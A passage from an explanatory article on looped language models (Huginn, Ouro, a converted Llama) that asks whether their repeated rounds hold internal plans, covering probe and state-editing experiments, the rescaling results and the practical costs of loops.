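| Edit the state to block the favoured branch | Switches to a branch the model already represents | Has to build a new route | Later rounds don't produce a new route |

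The third test is harder to interpret in Huginn because the model would probably undo a single edit made early in the loop. Geiping and colleagues found that it follows similar trajectories from different random starting states. An edit that failed to change the answer might therefore have faded, so experimenters would need to repeat it in each round or make it shortly before the loop ends. The Sokoban agent is easier to redirect because it relies on a plan carried over from earlier moves.

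How long a model takes to settle isn't a reliable substitute for these tests. When Geiping and colleagues had Huginn stop once its predictions had nearly stopped changing, it took about 3.5 more rounds per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. If each round were a step of reasoning, we might expect the opposite. But the counts are averages over all tokens in an answer, and a written maths solution contains many easily predicted symbols.

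### Has anyone looked for plans?

No published study appears to have tested Huginn, Ouro or the converted models with the kinds of plan probes and interventions used on Sokoban-playing networks. Researchers have probed these models for the answer to a question, but not for a sequence of future actions or an alternative that the model evaluated and rejected.

Zhu and colleagues say they could not manipulate Ouro's unwritten reasoning, so they relied on observing how its answers changed. This seems to be a limit of their experiment rather than of looped models, since Sesodia and colleagues swapped states between prompts in small looped transformers, and Viakhirev and colleagues changed what passes between rounds in Ouro itself. Ouro rescales its state at the end of each round. When Viakhirev and colleagues ran the larger model for four rounds and removed this rescaling from all but the last,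 its accuracy on Boolean circuits fell from 64.2% to zero because it stopped giving valid answers.

Ouro failed in that experiment because the edit gave its later layers a kind of state they had not received in training, not because a loop needs rescaling to work. Small models that Viakhirev and colleagues trained without rescaling between rounds did at least as well as models that had it, and they handled extra rounds better. An edit to a supposed plan could also fail, or appear to succeed, because it produced an unfamiliar state. Bush and colleagues' comparison with random vectors of similar size would therefore be just as important here.

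A good first experiment would use the converted Llama model, because its loop is stable and it can be compared with the ordinary model it was converted from. Researchers could train both on written mazes with several routes, probe every round for the next move from each square, and then edit the plan. If the looped model developed competing routes and the original didn't, that would be direct evidence that iteration matters for search in language models.

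### Loops in deployed frontier models

Much less is public about the largest commercial models. The OpenAI researchers who responded to the reports about GPT-6 Astra implied that the model has some looping. But the company doesn't appear to have published the size of the repeated block, the number of rounds, or whether that number varies from token to token, so any specific figures are rumours.

Sheffield and colleagues estimate that Astra may be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Such a model could run an ordinary stack of layers two or three times, repeat only part of its stack more often, or have more layers. The estimate does not show how Astra uses the extra depth, and no outside group can probe its internal states as researchers have probed Huginn's.

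Loops also have practical drawbacks that give developers a reason to keep them short. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each extra round makes the user wait longer and, with an ordinary cache, takes more memory. Looping also complicates reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason in writing. Zhu and colleagues tried it on Ouro and got no significant improvement, partly because the standard software for generating text quickly is built for models that use the same number of layers for every token. When they fixed the number of rounds at four, training ran normally but still brought no gain, perhaps because such small models had little left to learn from it.
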